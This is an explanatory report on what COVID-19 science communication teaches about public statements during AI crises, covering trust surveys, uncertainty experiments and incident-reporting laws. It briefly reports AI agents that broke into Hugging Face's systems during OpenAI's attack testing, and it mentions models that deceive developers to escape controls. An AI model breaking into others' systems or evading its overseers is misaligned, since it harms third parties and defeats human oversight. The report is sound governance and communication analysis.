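# Communicating during a fast-moving AI crisis: lessons from COVID-19 science communication

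## What an AI crisis shares with a pandemic, and where it differs

COVID-19, a respiratory disease caused by a new coronavirus, SARS-CoV-2, began infecting people in late 2019. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and called the outbreak a pandemic on 11 March. At that point nobody could say with confidence how deadly the virus was, how often people without symptoms passed it on, or whether masks would slow it down. Governments still closed schools and told people to stay at home, and scientists explained the advice on television while their colleagues were arguing about the studies behind it. They got a good deal wrong, and they changed their minds in public, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes late.

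COVID-19 left one of the largest records of people explaining unfinished science to a frightened public, and anyone who expects a serious accident with artificial intelligence (AI) has reason to read it. It is harder to say how much of that record applies to AI, because an AI system, unlike a virus, is a product. When it does damage, the company that owns it holds most of the evidence about what happened and has a financial stake in the answer.

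### AI incidents, AI crises and the people who speak in them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or in which a discovery made with AI reveals a serious danger. It becomes an AI crisis when the public or officials must decide what to do before the facts are settled. Most official definitions of an incident are narrower. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main ones. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the European Union's AI Act count only harm that has already happened, which excludes a dangerous discovery that has not yet hurt anyone. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes "near harm".

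In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, while OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to attack computer systems. Hugging Face could not yet say whose agents they were in its first public notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI identified them as its own models five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

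The other case is about encryption. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced jointly that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said they would not publish their methods. They had told the US government first, and on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to move to newer standards sooner (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

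Several groups speak publicly in cases like these. The developer of the model involved usually knows the most and has the most to lose. Outside evaluators test models or examine incidents but don't build the models themselves. After the July attack, OpenAI (2026) brought in two of them, METR and Redwood Research, to assess what its agents had done. Governments speak through the agency responsible for the subject, which in December meant the NSA and, in Britain, the national cyber security agency, the NCSC. Independent researchers comment too, some on blogs within days and others in papers months later. Journalists report all of this to the public. On 5 December, ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) stated the companies' finding as fact in its headline. The companies had withheld their methods, so no reporter could have asked a cryptographer to check them.

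### Terms that the pandemic made familiar

A preprint is a research paper made public before peer review, in which outside experts check a paper before a journal publishes it. On 22 June 2020, the Oxford researchers who ran the RECOVERY trial in British hospitals posted a preprint reporting that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published a peer-reviewed version in July.

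A retraction is the formal withdrawal of a published paper whose findings are no longer considered reliable. *The Lancet* retracted a study of the drug hydroxychloroquine on 4 June 2020, thirteen days after publishing it, because Surgisphere, the company that supplied the hospital data, would not give outside reviewers full access to them. A correction changes an earlier statement without withdrawing it. In August 2020, the UK government removed about 5,000 deaths from its official COVID-19 count when it stopped including people who had died more than 28 days after a positive test.

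*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes direct from indirect uncertainty. Direct uncertainty concerns the fact or number itself and is often expressed as a range. In May 2020, for example, the UK government put the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect, between 0.7 and 1.0. Indirect uncertainty concerns the quality of the underlying evidence. In June 2020, when the WHO first advised governments to encourage masks in crowded places, it added that high-quality, direct evidence for their use by healthy people was still lacking.

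People easily confuse how strong the evidence for a danger is with how large the danger is. Van der Bles and colleagues give the example of the WHO's cancer agency, which puts processed meat and cigarettes in the same class because the evidence against each is equally strong, although cigarettes are far more dangerous.

### Five conditions, and a test for what transfers

Where open communication worked during the pandemic, it depended on circumstances that nobody had arranged for that purpose. A practice from that period therefore transfers to an AI crisis if the condition that made it work also exists there, or if people can create it. The pandemic side of this comparison is documented, but the AI side is mostly inferred from two cases and from laws that took effect in 2026 or have not yet taken effect.

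During the pandemic, outsiders could gather their own evidence. Chinese scientists and an Australian colleague posted the virus's genome online in January 2020, and laboratories around the world built tests from it without asking anyone's permission. Doctors everywhere had their own patients to observe, so evidence from another country could contradict a wrong official claim within weeks. The clearest exception was the origin of the virus. In March 2021 the WHO's director-general said that the international team sent to Wuhan had struggled to get raw data on the earliest cases. Surgisphere's data also went unchecked until the reviewers asked for it.

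An AI crisis looks more like Wuhan, in that outsiders can often document the damage but seldom the cause. Hugging Face rebuilt the attack in hours from a log of more than 17,000 events, yet it could not tell which model had driven the agents. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) studied the same agents from published accounts because he had no access to their full transcripts, and he warned that this material was "already selected, summarized, and in places redacted by others".

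Verifying the encryption findings follows a similar pattern. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptography blog post about work the company published in July, treats a complete attack as easy to verify, since anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. A method that only speeds up an attack is harder to verify, because even with a computer-checked proof, an expert has to confirm that the theorem proved is the one that matters. In December the companies released neither code nor a proof.

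People could create the missing condition through an independent investigation, in which the investigated company does not control access, scope or publication. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and suggests narrower early ones that would get basic facts out sooner.

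Openness also rarely helped an attacker in the pandemic, because a virus cannot act on published information. Scientists could publish its genome or the number of free hospital beds without making the next infection likelier. In 2020 a team at the University of Bern did use the published sequence to rebuild the live virus, within a week of receiving the synthetic DNA, so anybody with a good enough laboratory could have done the same. But the virus was already spreading widely, so this added little danger. Candour about masks carried a more immediate risk, because officials feared that the public would buy up the supply that nurses needed. On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General told people to stop buying them.

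With encryption the danger is much greater. Someone who learns where a weakness lies may be able to exploit it, and a rival laboratory that learns only that one exists has reason to fund a search for it. Anthropic and OpenAI withheld their methods and even the exact dates of discovery. The July attack posed a smaller problem, and Hugging Face fixed the two flaws that had let the agents in and then described them. Fixing a flaw before explaining it makes openness about as safe as it was in the pandemic, but only where the fix takes days. Anthropic and OpenAI knew about the encryption problem before almost anyone else, and they expect to finish moving their own systems to new encryption in the first half of 2027. Until organisations have moved, the case for secrecy holds, and outsiders have to take a good deal on trust.

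The epidemiologists who briefed the public during COVID-19 had reputations at stake, but unlike AI companies, they were not selling the source of the danger. Vaccine makers did have a product to sell, and the handling of AstraZeneca's vaccine is probably the pandemic's most useful precedent for AI. On 22 March 2021 the company announced that its vaccine was 79% effective in a large, mainly US trial. The independent board monitoring the trial objected that the company might have used outdated figures, and a US government institute made the objection public within a day. Later that week, AstraZeneca issued a new figure of 76%. The change was small, but the precedent is useful because people with no stake in the vaccine had already seen the data and a public body was willing to publicize their concerns.

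A developer sells the technology at issue, so its account may be biased in either direction. It gains from a modest account of the harm when it faces blame, but may gain from a dramatic one when its unreleased model has found something alarming, because the alarm also advertises the model. Two rivals made the December announcement together, which gives some protection against boasting by either but not against an interest they share. In July, METR and Redwood Research came closest to filling the role of the trial's monitoring board, but OpenAI engaged them after the attack, while the board was in place before the trial had any results.

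In 2020 the public could also act on what they were told, by keeping their distance, washing their hands and staying at home with a cough. Advice that people can act on gives them a reason to listen to the next piece. But some people could not afford to follow it. In surveys that Louise Smith and colleagues ran across the UK between March 2020 and January 2021, only about 43% of people with symptoms said they had isolated for the full period, and people in hardship were less likely to have done so.

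Hugging Face could ask its users to replace their access tokens, the passwords that programs use to log in, and to review recent activity on their accounts. The December warnings gave ordinary people nothing comparable to do. The NSA was addressing operators of national security systems and the NCSC was addressing organisations, while someone with a phone and a bank account could only install updates as they arrived and wait. Officials also said there was no immediate threat. Since only a few thousand specialists, perhaps more, had much to do in response, the pandemic's methods for changing a whole population's behaviour are a poor model for that case.

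Finally, during the pandemic there were recognised bodies whose job was to speak. Nearly every country had a national health authority, and the WHO had rules about when governments must raise the alarm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) notes that under those rules a country must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new human influenza.

Recognizing a risk in advance did not ensure that governments had the right bodies in place to respond to it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, recall that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but that the preparations missed COVID-19's defining feature, its spread by people without symptoms. They also cite a study by Chatham House, a London research institute, of the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry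 ransomware attack and COVID-19, which found that governments put their response networks together only during each crisis.

### Which official channels exist for AI

AI has no equivalent of the World Health Organization, but some governments now require developers to report incidents. The deadlines below come from Sidhu and colleagues and from *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The start dates of the three laws come from Mengesha and colleagues.

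| Rule | What the developer reports | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | "Serious incidents", such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose models (voluntary) | Serious incidents with the models that carry most risk | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Published July 2025 |
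| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Nearly all of these duties depend on harm that can be confirmed. Gomez and colleagues found only one trigger in the EU and Californian laws that clearly doesn't require it, a clause in SB 53 about models that deceive their developer to escape its controls. A laboratory that discovered a weakness in encryption without harming anyone would probably have had no duty to report it under either law. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government anyway, which is reassuring about them but is little evidence that the next company would do the same.

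Gomez and colleagues propose something closer to the WHO's list. An incident would go straight to international attention, regardless of the damage so far, if a model had helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone had taken a copy of a model's weights (the files that make up a trained model) from the developer, or if the developer had lost control of a model. The July attack would plausibly have met the third condition. The December discovery meets none of them, so a list like this would need another entry for discoveries.

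These rules require companies to report to officials, but they don't cover what officials then tell the public. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of national arrangements, gives separate scores for whether an official reporting channel exists, whether formal arrangements exist for sharing the reports or notifying the public, and whether officials have published records of handling actual incidents since 2024. In 2020 a health ministry might receive the day's figures in the morning and read them out on television in the afternoon. An AI regulator may well receive reports but have no established way to inform the public.

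China has gone furthest in grouping AI with disease as a potential emergency. Zhang and colleagues report that the country's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the dangers that require "mass monitoring and prevention". Guidelines issued that September sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. Britain has done a lot of work on AI policy, but its risk register treats AI as a chronic problem rather than a possible emergency, and Mengesha and colleagues could find no body responsible for working out what the whole government would need in an AI crisis.

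Their answer is to ask what a government would need in many different crises, rather than guess which one will come. They wrote scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks, and listed 65 things a government might have to do. They then rated 13 of these on whether a government could do them in time without preparing beforehand. They found that 12 of the 13 mostly needed advance preparation, but each had at most two ratings, so the numbers are only illustrative. Coordination appeared useful under nearly every strategy they tried, and the two steps they recommend first need few resources. A government can name a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis, and it can check now whether that institution has working contacts with the AI laboratories, the companies that deploy their models and the regulators of allied countries.

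## How trust in scientists changed during COVID-19, and why

Anyone speaking in an AI crisis starts with the trust the public already has in people like them, and the pandemic is the best-measured case of that trust under strain. Trust in science rose sharply in Germany in the first weeks of the pandemic, held up in Finland for two years and fell by more than twenty points among American Republicans. Some surveys measure trust in "scientists" and others trust in doctors, health agencies or "science and research", and people answer these questions quite differently.

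### Germany, Britain and Finland

Germany has the cleanest before-and-after comparison because its Science Barometer, an annual telephone survey of about 1,000 people, was already running. *An anchor in troubled times* (Bromme, Mede and colleagues, 2022) reports that average trust in science and research, on a five-point scale, was 3.44 in September 2019, 4.00 in mid-April 2020, 3.87 in late May and 3.71 in early November. About half of the gain had gone within seven months, but trust was still higher than before the pandemic. It had risen most among people with more education. As the year went on, supporters of the right-wing populist party AfD were more likely than others to lose trust.

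The main British study relied on people's memories. For *Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased* (Radrizzani, Fonseca and colleagues, 2023), a polling company asked 2,035 adults in June 2021, some months after vaccinations began, whether they trusted scientists "more, less, or about the same" as at the start of the pandemic. Of these, 33% said more, 7% said less and 60% said about the same. Someone who was glad to have a vaccine might well have answered "more", so the survey also asked about geologists, who had played no part in the response. Ninety percent reported no change in their trust in geologists, which suggests that the gain for scientists was related to the pandemic.

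The same survey found that people's views had moved further apart. It asked people to recall whether, before the pandemic, they would have agreed that those in charge of new genetic science "cannot be trusted to act in society's interests", and which way their view had moved since. People who remembered being distrustful tended to have become more distrustful, and those who remembered being trusting tended to have become more trusting. Age and earlier trust predicted who had changed, but political attitudes did not.

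The British gain doesn't seem to have lasted. *Public losing trust in scientists, finds major UK poll* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that a long-running survey found scientists less well regarded than before the pandemic, although most people still viewed them favourably. *The surprising truth about trust in science* (Pearson, 2026), a *Nature* feature, reports a steeper decline, with the share of people in Britain who trusted science "a lot" falling from 63% in 2020 to 34% in a survey published in April 2026. Some of that fall may be due to a difference in survey method. The research group More in Common, which worked on the later survey, cites a 2020 landline poll of 1,000 people that is probably the source of the 63%, and people often give a human interviewer warmer answers than a web form.

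In Finland, the public rated the scientists and the ministry they advised differently. *Trust in scientific institutions and experts during the first 2 years* (Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen, 2024) analyses five surveys from April 2020 to March 2022, with 5,448 responses in total. After adjusting for age, sex, education and party, the odds of respondents saying that the national health institute (THL) had handled the crisis well were about twice as high in March 2022 as in April 2020. The odds for the health ministry fell by nearly 30% in the first six months and did not recover until March 2022. Trust in university experts on COVID-19 declined slightly, perhaps because THL had become the main scientific voice. The ratings of THL and the ministry measure perceived performance, which is close to trust but not the same, and sceptics may have become less willing to answer surveys over time.

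### The United States

Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, has asked people since 2016 how much confidence they have in various groups "to act in the best interests of the public". The table gives the share who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount". Each figure is the sum of two rounded percentages, so it may be off by one percentage point.

| Group | April 2020 | Autumn 2023 | October 2025 |
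|---|---|---|---|
| Medical scientists | 89% | 78% | 79% |
| Scientists | 87% | 73% | 77% |
| School principals | 83% | 66% | 70% |
| The military | 83% | 74% | 76% |
| Police officers | 78% | 69% | 70% |
| Religious leaders | 63% | 54% | 56% |
| Business leaders | 48% | 35% | 36% |
| Journalists | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| Elected officials | 36% | 25% | 28% |

In 2025, 77% of Americans had confidence in scientists, down from 87% in April 2020 and 86% in January 2019, but close to the 76% recorded in 2016. Confidence had risen before the pandemic, and the later decline mostly reversed that gain.

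The loss was also concentrated among Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* shows confidence among Republicans and people who lean Republican falling by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021. It has changed little since, and stood at 65% in October 2025. Among Democrats it was 90%, almost the same as in 2020.

Trust in doctors and health agencies changed differently from trust in scientists. *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Perlis, Ognyanova and colleagues, 2024) reports a steep fall in trust in physicians and hospitals, based on surveys in all 50 states. But *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* (Rozansky, 2026) reports that people's confidence in their own provider stayed high in Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys from April 2021 to August 2026.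 In the same surveys, confidence in US health institutions has declined since President Trump's second term began in January 2025. Pew found no comparable drop for scientists between October 2024 and October 2025, so the public seems to have been judging the agencies separately from scientists.

SSRS's *Americans more confident in career scientists at U.S. health agencies than leaders* (2026) reports that the 1,650 adults Annenberg surveyed in February 2026 had significantly more confidence in career scientists at three federal health agencies than in the agencies' leaders. None of these surveys tested whether this holds outside health, but if it does, a government explaining an AI incident would do better to put forward a technical official than a political appointee.

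### The rest of the world

Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, asked 71,922 people the same twelve questions about scientists' competence, honesty, goodwill and openness to other people's views between November 2022 and August 2023. The average score was 3.62 out of 5, and no country's average was low. Scientists scored highest on competence (4.02) and lowest on openness (3.33), and only 42% of people believed that scientists pay attention to what others think. The survey was conducted only once, so it cannot show how the pandemic changed trust. The team warns that translated questions may not mean the same thing everywhere, so small differences between countries deserve little weight.

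Wellcome (2026), a British health foundation, surveyed more than 140,000 people in 140 countries, following earlier rounds in 2018 and 2020. *Around the World, Trust in Science Is Falling* (Salisbury, 2026) reports that 77% of people had at least some trust in science in 2018, 80% in 2020 and only 72% in the latest round. The share with little or no trust was 13% in both earlier rounds and is now 19%. In the United States, 52% trust science "a lot", compared with 26% worldwide. This is compatible with the decline Pew found, since a country can lose trust and still have more than most. Trust also differed by financial situation, with 39% of people who felt comfortable on their income trusting science a lot, compared with 20% of those who were struggling.

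### What moved trust

Scientists who worry about public trust often blame the confusing way pandemic research reached people, through preprints, retractions and experts contradicting each other on television. Trend surveys provide almost no evidence about the effect of preprints and retractions, because they didn't ask about them. *Political polarization of trust in science* (Hyde, 2026) cites research on how people used COVID-19 retractions selectively, as evidence that institutions were corrupt. That research covers how people who already distrusted science used retractions, but not how many others began to distrust science because of them.

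The limited evidence on disagreement among experts mostly suggests that it did not reduce trust. As the pandemic went on, fewer people in the Finnish surveys agreed that "science cannot be trusted because experts in the same field may disagree completely", even though THL and the ministry openly disagreed over restrictions in autumn 2021. THL's ratings also rose, although it changed its advice on masks during 2020 and suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine in March 2021. In Germany, people on average considered scientists' controversies about the virus helpful, and this view hardly changed during 2020 while trust was declining.

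Party politics is a much better supported explanation. Finns and Americans had access to the same retracted papers, but trust in Finland's health institute, THL, grew, while American Republicans lost confidence in scientists within twenty months. No major Finnish party had campaigned against vaccines. Still, supporters of the right-wing Finns Party rated THL lower than any other party's voters did, so a political divide can exist without leaders pushing it. Cologna and colleagues found no credible link between left–right position and trust in scientists in 41 countries. In some Eastern European, Southeast Asian and African countries, people on the right trusted scientists more. They suggest that what party leaders say about scientists may matter more than ideology itself.

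Some of the American gap arose without anyone changing their mind about science. Pearson reports work by the political scientist James Druckman, who found that for decades religious people, who tend to trust science less, have been moving to the Republicans, and graduates to the Democrats. That shift can explain a slow widening over many years, but it can hardly explain most of a 22-point fall between the spring of 2020 and the end of 2021.

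Trust also depended on how governments performed and what they asked of people, although lockdowns didn't reliably damage it. Jallinoja and colleagues attribute the Finnish ministry's early decline partly to the government's reluctance to recommend masks. They also cite a Dutch analysis in which lockdown raised trust in both government and science, and Radrizzani and colleagues mention a similar result from New Zealand. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who studies science communication at the University of Pennsylvania, told Pearson that people often object to the policies that follow from science rather than to the science. The American table is consistent with her view. School principals, who had to run closed or masked schools but didn't have to explain preprints, lost 17 points between 2020 and 2023, compared with 14 for scientists and 13 for business leaders. If muddled scientific communication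 had been the main cause, scientists should have lost much more trust than the other groups.

Very little of the long-run change can be attributed to any single communication practice. Jamieson thinks scientists lost some trust by failing to say that their conclusions might change. She may be right, but this is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement. Even if a communicator handles every preprint perfectly, the effect is unlikely to be visible in national trust figures.

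### The *Nature* endorsement experiment

The clearest causal evidence concerns *Nature*'s decision to endorse Joe Biden for president in October 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) describes an experiment with 4,260 Americans recruited online the following summer. Zhang randomly assigned half of them to read a summary of the endorsement, which criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic, and the other half to read about the journal's new visual design. Because the assignment was random, any later difference between the groups can be attributed to what they read.

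Among Trump supporters, reading about the endorsement cut trust in *Nature* as a well-informed source by 0.85 standard deviations, a very large effect for a short text, and trust in its impartiality by 0.63. When the survey offered everyone free articles from a choice of sources on how well vaccines worked against new variants, 37% of Trump supporters in the control group asked for *Nature*'s. Reading about the endorsement lowered that share by 14 percentage points. The survey took place in the summer of 2021, as the Delta variant was spreading and Americans were searching for it online more than ever. Biden supporters hardly reacted, and the message did not persuade people that Biden would have handled the pandemic better.

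The effect was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement unlikely as among those who had assumed there would be one. This suggests that they learned something new about the journal and were not merely irritated by a reminder of politics. It also implies that a body with a reputation for neutrality would lose the most trust by taking sides, though Zhang didn't test this.

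The endorsement also lowered people's ratings of scientists in general, but by much less: 0.13 standard deviations on being well informed and 0.16 on being unbiased. Very roughly, a fall of 0.16 would reduce the share of a group with confidence in scientists from 85% to about 81%. Confidence among Republicans actually fell by 22 points, and only some of them can have heard about the endorsement. The experiment measured opinions minutes after people read the message, so it can't show how long the effect lasted. It does show that a scientific institution can lose the attention of the people it most needs to reach if it appears partisan. Advocating a policy may be safer than backing a candidate. Zhang points to an earlier experiment in which climate scientists who argued for particular policies lost little or no credibility.

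### Why more trust is not always better

A fall in trust is not always a loss, because people can trust a source that is not trustworthy, meaning they rely on it without good reason. Before *The Lancet* retracted its hydroxychloroquine study, a sceptic would have been nearer the truth than a reader who trusted it. Cologna and colleagues also say that low trust can be reasonable, and give the example of scientists who ignored ethical rules in experiments on people who were not white.

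On this view, the aim is warranted trust, which rises and falls with the quality of the source. Reif, Guenther and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in science during the COVID-19 pandemic*, similarly distinguish between blind and informed trust. In their online survey of South Africans in late 2020, 30% of respondents belonged to a "fully trusting" group. The sample was younger and better educated than the country's population, but given the group's label, it is fair to ask whether a communicator should want everyone to be in it.

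Hyde argues that conservatives trust science less than it deserves and liberals trust it more than it deserves, but admits that there is little evidence for this model. Hyde interprets the *Nature* experiment as showing that liberal trust rose, but the gain among Biden supporters was small and statistically clear on only one of Zhang's measures.

The article's example of doctors who disclose their financial interests is more persuasive. Some patients trust the doctor less because they had assumed there were no such interests, and others trust the doctor more because they take disclosure as a sign of honesty. Neither group has worked out whether the interest affects the advice. By the same logic, a developer that publishes a frank-looking incident report could gain trust without giving anyone a way to check the report.

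A serious argument against officials volunteering every doubt is that compliance saves lives in an emergency. In much of Europe in March 2020, infections were doubling roughly every three days, so a week's hesitation meant about five times as many infections. Few people could evaluate the case for staying at home in that time, and anyone who refused put others at risk. Officials who voice all their doubts will lose some people who would otherwise have complied, and a few deaths may result. The surveys give this argument some support. Radrizzani and colleagues found that people whose trust in scientists had grown were more willing to be vaccinated, and in Zhang's experiment, fewer people asked for vaccine information when trust fell.

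The argument is strongest where the advice is sound and easy to follow, as with handwashing. It depends on officials knowing that they are right, which they often don't in a fast-moving crisis. When they are wrong, obedience spreads the mistake just as efficiently. People who followed the US Surgeon General's request in February 2020 bought no masks, and five weeks later the government was recommending cloth face coverings. The vaccine finding is also only a correlation, since people who already wanted the vaccine may have come to think better of the scientists who made it.

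The case for compliance is also weaker when the people who have to act are security specialists, as they were in December. They need to know how strong the evidence is before they spend a year's budget replacing their encryption, so warranted trust is more useful to them even if speed is all that matters.

### Where an AI developer would start

AI developers are both scientists and businesspeople, so the public's likely initial trust in them has to be estimated from trust in similar groups. Research Agenda's *Data* (2026) reports a survey of 4,262 UK adults by King's College London, published in September. While 63% gave scientists overall at least seven out of ten for trust, only 34% had high trust in scientists who work for private companies, and 42% in those who work for government. Pew's American figures show a similar gap, with 77% confident in scientists and 36% in business leaders.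 None of these questions was about AI, and a university AI researcher might be trusted much more than the head of an AI company.

Scientists' dependence on funders is a plausible reason for the gap. When the German Science Barometer offered respondents three reasons for distrusting scientists, they agreed most with this one, by an average of 3.87 out of 5 in 2019 and 3.50 in 2020. The King's survey also found that trust had less to do with expertise than with whether people felt scientists were "on the side of people like them". A developer that responds to public doubts by demonstrating how capable its researchers are may therefore fail to address those doubts.

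Companies can still win trust quickly. Radrizzani and colleagues asked half of their sample whether they had come to trust pharmaceutical companies "e.g. Pfizer" more or less. The other half got the same question with GlaxoSmithKline, which had no vaccine in the news, as the example. The gain in trust appeared among those given Pfizer, the vaccine maker. An AI developer could benefit in the same way if its model found a dangerous flaw and the company then helped to repair it. People would have good reason to credit the company for the repair, but the repair would be little evidence that its account of its next accident was complete.

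## Writing the first public statement while facts are uncertain

An AI developer probably starts with less public trust than a university scientist, and people will also judge it by its first statement about an incident. The developer has to write that statement within hours, usually before anyone knows the cause or how many people are affected. Health agencies have had this problem for decades. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) trains officials in a method called crisis and emergency risk communication, and the WHO published guidelines for communicating during outbreaks in 2005. Shortly before and during COVID-19, researchers tested parts of this advice in randomised experiments, mostly by giving people different versions of a short text and asking how much they trusted it. None of the experiments dealt with AI or with a company explaining harm caused by its own product,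 so applying their results to an AI incident is inference.

### Speaking now or waiting

Two of CDC's six principles, "be first" and "be right", can conflict. ASSET's *Crisis and emergency risk communication (CERC)*, a summary from a European research project, explains that speed matters because people often come to prefer the first source they hear from. According to the WHO guidelines, the first official announcement also shapes public trust for the rest of an outbreak. Accuracy matters because it establishes credibility.

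An early statement can be accurate if it says very little. CDC's *Message Template for the First Minutes of All Emergencies*, written with suspected terrorism in mind, has officials say that they believe a serious incident has happened and give the time and place. They add that they don't know the cause, are investigating and will provide updates. An agency can issue this statement within minutes and will rarely have to withdraw any of it.

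Organisations also stay silent because the news is bad. Peter Sandman, an American consultant who spent decades advising companies and governments on risk communication, used to give such clients a rough calculation. In Critical Mention's interview *An Expert Explains Why So Much COVID-19 Crisis Communication Has Failed*, he supposes that a story does 20 times as much harm to an organisation's reputation when somebody else uncovers it as when the organisation discloses it. Silence then does less expected harm only if the chance of exposure is below one in twenty. At one in ten, the expected damage from keeping quiet is twice the damage from owning up. The figure of 20 is a guess, and the calculation leaves out the customers who remain at risk while the company says nothing. It still suggests that a developer should not count on secrecy when its model has damaged someone else's systems. In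 July the first public notice of the attack came from its victim, Hugging Face.

The risk of helping attackers is a better reason to withhold information, but it usually justifies leaving out a detail rather than publishing nothing. A company can ask customers to change their passwords without describing the flaw that exposed the passwords.

Fear of a false alarm is harder to dismiss. Sandman answers that an organisation is "damned if you over-reassure and merely darned if you over-alarm", because people forgive a danger that turns out smaller than they feared much more readily than one that turns out larger. He blames official reassurance in January and February 2020 for the slow response to the virus, and then for lockdowns that he considers wider than necessary. This is an experienced adviser's interpretation, which no experiment could settle, and he concedes that crisis communication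 is "far from a definitive science". The advice also needs adjusting for AI developers, who can gain from alarm in a way that health departments can't.

Much of the delay comes from deciding who may speak. The chapter on crisis plans in CDC's *CERC* (2014) suggests that planning may matter more than the plan, because people build relationships and trust while doing it. A developer could settle in advance who may publish a notice at three in the morning, and whether that person needs a lawyer's approval first.

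### Known facts, open questions and work under way

The *Template for First Message in a Public Health Emergency* from NWCPHP, a training centre at the University of Washington, lists what the statement should include: empathy, the confirmed facts, what nobody knows yet, how the organisation plans to find out, a commitment to help and directions to further information. CDC's *Crisis Emergency Risk Communication Checklist* also advises officials to say that they have a process for learning more and to acknowledge the distress that not knowing causes. It suggests telling people that it must be awful to hear that nobody can answer their question right now.

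During COVID-19, health officials could usually confirm a case with a laboratory test. In an AI incident, a developer has its own logs, customer reports and perhaps the model's explanation of what it did. These sources are not equally reliable, so the statement should name the source of each fact. It shouldn't present a model's account of its own behaviour as confirmed until somebody has checked it against the logs.

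The phrase "no evidence" needs special care. It can mean that investigators looked hard and found nothing, or that they had hardly begun to look, and frightened readers tend to assume the first. On 14 January 2020 the WHO reported on Twitter that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence" that the virus passed between people. Six days later, China confirmed that it did. When a company writes "we have no evidence of misuse" on the first morning of a crisis, it nearly always means that it has hardly begun to look.

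Sandman argues that speakers have to "proclaim" uncertainty, not just acknowledge it, because a message sounds more certain at each step as reporters write it up, editors revise it and readers remember it. His model is David Heymann of the WHO, who said early in the 2003 SARS outbreak, "We are building our boat and sailing it at the same time," which nobody could report as a confident claim. Sandman recommends delivering tentative content in a confident tone, and lists subjects on which officials got this wrong in 2020, including spread by people without symptoms, everyday mask-wearing and the relative importance of droplets, aerosols and surfaces.

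He also claims, based on his own clients' reactions, that tentative advice persuades people better than confident advice. The experiments don't support this, at least when people first hear the message.

### Putting uncertainty into words

The main experiments began before the pandemic. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online studies. In the first, 1,122 people read a single figure, such as an estimate that Britain had 1,484,000 unemployed people. One group read only the figure, a second also read a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000"), and a third read, instead of the range, that there was some uncertainty and the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 for the figure alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51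 with the verbal statement.

The team then ran the test on the BBC News website. On 15 October 2019, readers of a live article on the labour market saw one of three versions of its opening figure: unemployment of 3.9%, "an estimated 3.9%", or an estimated 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)". A short survey was answered by 1,531 of them. Those who saw the range considered the figure slightly less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians behind it as much as the others did.

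In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and one version of the text added a range of 10% to 34%. A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain in May 2020, used daily deaths, either for the past week (555, range 439 to 698) or as a forecast for the next week (591, range 371 to 1,081).

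The table gives the change in trust, in standard deviations, compared with people who read the bare number. "None" means the team found no statistically significant change.

| Experiment | Number, when given a range | Number, when told it "could be higher or lower" | People behind the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four studies pooled | −0.15 | −0.55 | None for the range, −0.21 for the words |
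| BBC News readers | None | Not tested | None |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.11 | −0.19 | None for the range, −0.09 for the words |
| Kerr and colleagues, Britain | None | −0.25 | None for either |

These effects are small. If one person who read the bare number and one who read the range were picked at random, an effect of −0.15 means the first would trust the number more in roughly 54 cases out of 100, where 50 would mean no difference. At −0.55, the largest drop in trust when the uncertainty was put into words, it would be about 65. Giving a range barely reduces trust, while a vague admission of doubt reduces it somewhat, probably because it leaves people to imagine how wrong the number might be.

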